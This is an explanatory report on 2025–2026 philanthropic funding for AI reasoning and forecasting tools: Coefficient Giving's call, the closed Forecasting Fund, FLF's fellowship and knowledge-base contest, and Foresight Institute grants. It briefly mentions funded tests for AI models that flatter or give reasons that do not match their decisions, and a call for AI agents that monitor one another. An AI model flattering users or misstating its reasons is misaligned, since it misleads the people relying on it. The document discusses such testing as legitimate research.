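Coefficient Giving wanted forecasts to be relevant as well as accurate, meaning they should help someone decide what to do. Few people would act differently if a candidate's chance of winning rose from 45% to 60%. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful to a government choosing a tax.

The sound-reasoning half was closer to Forethought's sketches. It included fact-checkers, tools that trace a claim to its first source, and versions of Community Notes for other settings. An "arbitrator" would help opponents understand each other, perhaps by reading their debate and suggesting bets they could make. Coefficient Giving also wanted tests of whether AI models are calibrated, consistent and free of flattery. One test would ask a model to justify an answer, then change the factor it cited. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan is the applicant's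 low income, a much higher income should change the answer.

Coefficient Giving expected to fund more work on forecasting than on sound reasoning because it was more confident about what it wanted in forecasting, though it said this might change. Finnveden had substantial input into the call, which makes it the closest any large funder came to directly adopting an agenda. It's hard to say whether his published lists influenced the call or only his advice did.

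### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate grantmaking area in February 2024 (Tereick 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). The fund became inactive on 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gives no reason for the closure on the fund's page or in its notice to applicants.

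It is also hard to find out which proposals won funding. *QuantSightBench*, a test of how well AI models give ranges for numerical forecasts, appeared in April 2026, and one of its authors thanks Coefficient Giving for financial support. But the acknowledgement mentions neither the call for proposals nor an amount, and the support may have been for something else.

A shortage of good proposals probably doesn't explain the closure. The announcement came 19 days after the deadline, and Coefficient Giving had given itself six to eight weeks to respond to each applicant. Its staff may have been disappointed by the proposals they had already read, but that would be a reason to make fewer grants rather than close the fund.

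Some people thought forecasting had already received enough money. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on it. The author can point to hens freed from cages and lives saved by malaria nets, but not to decisions that forecasts clearly improved. The author argues that if forecasts were that useful, donors would mostly pay forecasters to answer important questions. Donors have mostly paid for platforms and software instead.

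The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that forecasts had informed some very important decisions, but that the institute could share most of the details only with its funders. The chief executive also admitted to "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether the research would have enough impact in future. Confidential advice can be valuable, but outsiders can't be expected to trust an organisation that promotes forecasting to judge its value for them.

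AI progress had also weakened part of the case for the call. Coefficient Giving thought that leading models might match superforecasters before 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity on its benchmark in July 2026. A two-year grant to build a more accurate forecaster could easily have paid for something that ordinary models would soon do anyway, as Finnveden had warned. Work on explaining forecasts and choosing useful questions, which was also on the list, didn't become obsolete in the same way, but it lost its dedicated funder just as accuracy stopped being the main problem.

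### Stipends, prizes and small grants

The Future of Life Foundation supported people earlier in the process through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. It offered each fellow a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 and space in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows were to plan and build pilot tools for epistemics and coordination, then show them to possible funders. The AI writer of Community Notes described earlier is the best-known tool linked to the fellowship.

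The foundation's announcement has much in common with Forethought's March 2025 paper, including the hope that better tools could prevent catastrophic mistakes and make AI companies less likely to race. Applications closed less than three months after that paper came out. The paper may plausibly have influenced the announcement, but the announcement doesn't credit any published agenda. The fellowship ended before Forethought published its design sketches, so it can't have been a response to them.

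Forethought told a reader of its newsletter that several of the fellows' projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, and that more fellowships were possible but uncertain. It didn't name the projects or say how much support they were getting, so some may be continuing only as one person's unpaid work.

In 2026 the foundation held a competition for ways to use AI to build knowledge bases that other people can check and extend. FLF's *Lab leaks black holes and eggs epistemic case study* set three test cases: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for people. The first is especially hard because six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence gave results spanning 23 orders of magnitude. A useful tool would have to show where those analyses diverge.

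Prizes ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, and by 1 October the foundation had awarded more than $200,000. It expected to offer further paid work to about three-quarters of any $50,000 winners. This competition is the closest funded match to Forethought's design for tracing claims to their sources, but much of the money may have rewarded work that was already under way. Lewis (2026), in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, describes winning with HowTruthful, a site Lewis was already developing. The site shows a statement with the arguments for and against it, and each argument has its own page of arguments. The $5,000 came with no conditions, and Lewis valued the encouragement as well as the money.

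Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports new science and technology, has asked for projects nearly the same as some of Finnveden's. Its call on automating research and forecasting lists tools for past-casting and systems that generate large numbers of self-resolving questions. Grants typically range from $10,000 to more than $300,000. The institute gives out $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in total, and this call also covers AI research assistants, so forecasting gets only part of the money. Past projects include an open-source forecasting assistant, an experiment on whether AI agents forecast better after debating each other, and a program that estimates whether scientific findings are reliable. The institute doesn't list what each one cost.

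A newer call, Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability*, covers AI tools for group deliberation and cooperation, and ways for AI agents to monitor and verify one another. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000. The deadline was 31 October 2026 and review takes about three months, so results are due in early 2027. The institute strongly favours people who will regularly work in person at one of its sites, which may rule out good applicants who live elsewhere.

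A few other grants have published amounts:

- In 2026 the Packard Foundation gave $250,000 for an AI tool that would help policymakers understand public opinion through citizens' assemblies. The recipient was The Change Org Charitable Foundation.
- The blogger Scott Alexander's grant programme gave Markus Englund $50,000 for software that detects fabricated data, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Englund had scanned 92 papers and found irregularities in five. The grant pays for 20,000 more, or $2.50 a paper.
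- Before the 2026 call, Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $532,400 for contests between AI and human forecasters (*Metaculus forecasting tournaments*) and the Forecasting Research Institute $100,000 toward an AI forecasting benchmark (*Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark*).

Open Philanthropy made both of those forecasting grants from its AI risk budget, through a call for tests of AI agents. So forecasting projects were competing for AI safety money before the Forecasting Fund closed.

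The foundation's sister organisation, the Future of Life Institute, seems to have had other priorities. The eight grants highlighted in its *2025 Grants* went to projects such as journalism about AI companies, films, and a fellowship for policy careers in Europe, and none was for a reasoning tool. The institute made many other grants that year through separate calls, so these eight are only weak evidence about its overall spending.

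### Which tools got the money

The table covers the funders above. "None" means they have no readily traceable award with a published amount for that kind of tool. They or others may still have paid for one.

| Kind of tool | Who asked for it | Awards with published amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Coefficient Giving, Foresight Institute | $632,400, before the 2026 call |
| Claim checking and source tracing | Coefficient Giving, Future of Life Foundation | Over $200,000 in prizes, plus $50,000 for detecting fabricated data |
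| Deliberation | Coefficient Giving, Foresight Institute | $250,000 |
| Tests of AI honesty | Coefficient Giving | None |
| Verification | Foresight Institute, mainly between AI agents | None, with decisions due in 2027 |
| Negotiation | Foresight Institute, as part of cooperation | None |
| Personal advice | Foresight Institute, for research assistants only | None |
| Track records for public figures | Nobody by name | None |
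| AI for philosophy | Nobody by name | None since the $25,000 essay contest of 2024 |

Only forecasting has had substantial funding, especially if the older money for human forecasters counts. Claim checking and deliberation have had enough to build prototypes. The fellowship may also have paid for tools in the lower rows, since it covered epistemics and coordination in general.

The outcome of Coefficient Giving's call is the biggest gap in the public record and could change several rows. Private donations are also hard to track. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the first AI note writer on X, but Young's account of the project gives no amount. AI companies fund many honesty tests themselves, and governments may fund verification in secret. Funders rarely publish rejected applications, so an empty row could mean that they turned down good proposals or that nobody applied.

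### Why the gaps?

Forecasting is easy to measure, which probably helped it get money first. Tests of AI honesty also produce numbers, but no award for them can be traced. Good measurement didn't save the Forecasting Fund either. Its grantees could show how accurate forecasts were, but critics wanted to know whether the forecasts had improved any decisions.

Donors don't seem to have mainly filled gaps left by the market, since forecasting should then have come near the bottom. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars, according to the forum post against forecasting grants. Coefficient Giving said it wanted to add what AI companies wouldn't provide by default, and it held for-profit applicants to a higher standard, yet it expected to spend most on forecasting. Commercial demand better explains the lack of grants for negotiation software, which companies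 such as Walmart already buy. It can't explain the empty row for verification, where demand is weak.

A shortage of founders is a more serious possibility. EA Funds, which is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, expects a lot of money to arrive soon and too few organisations to use it. A fund manager writes in *Closing the LTFF* that other funders want to know how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. But no funding call named a reliability tracker or an AI philosopher, so funders can't blame the absence of those tools on a lack of applicants.

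Doubts about adoption apply to almost everything on the lists. Coefficient Giving looked for evidence that important decision-makers wanted a tool, which is hard to provide before the tool exists. A commenter on the forum post, who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, was confident that organisations spending over $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, but thought the vast majority would do nothing substantive with them. A funder who believes this has good reason to pay for one government department to use an existing forecaster before paying for another.

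The explanation that best fits the events of 2026 is that funders preferred other AI safety work. Coefficient Giving moved its remaining forecasting grants into funds such as Navigating Transformative AI, which supports technical safety research, policy work and training for the field, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. EA Funds has similar priorities and treats forecasting as a supporting field. An AI fact-checking tool for newspapers would now compete for funding with research on deceptive AI models, and would probably lose. Forecasts about AI have a better chance. The Forecasting Research Institute says most of its funding has already gone to projects on AI or on automating forecasting.

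### How far the money would go

Forethought suggested that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should turn to useful AI applications. For comparison with the grants, if the field had 1,000 people and each cost $200,000 a year, paying 300 of them would cost $60 million a year.

If Coefficient Giving had spent the full $10 million in one year, it would have paid for 50 people. Foresight Institute's entire annual budget would pay for about 27 more. The prizes, the Packard grant and the money for detecting fabricated data, about $500,000 together, would pay for two or three. The total is about 80 people, or 8% of the field. This is an overestimate, because Coefficient Giving cut back its plans and Foresight Institute funds many other things. A 12-week fellowship adds less than a quarter of a year's work per fellow.

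Money wasn't scarce overall. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, so the planned call was worth at most 1% of a year's giving. The same funder's 2025 call for technical AI safety research was worth about $40 million, at least four times as much as the planned call, according to Longterm Wiki, a database that checks its entries against funders' announcements.

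However, Forethought also counts automated safety research toward its 30%, and some of that $40 million may have gone to it. If half did, it would pay for another 100 people and raise the share from 8% to 18%. The share therefore depends heavily on how much ordinary safety research counts as building useful AI tools, but the empty rows in the table would stay empty however much is counted.
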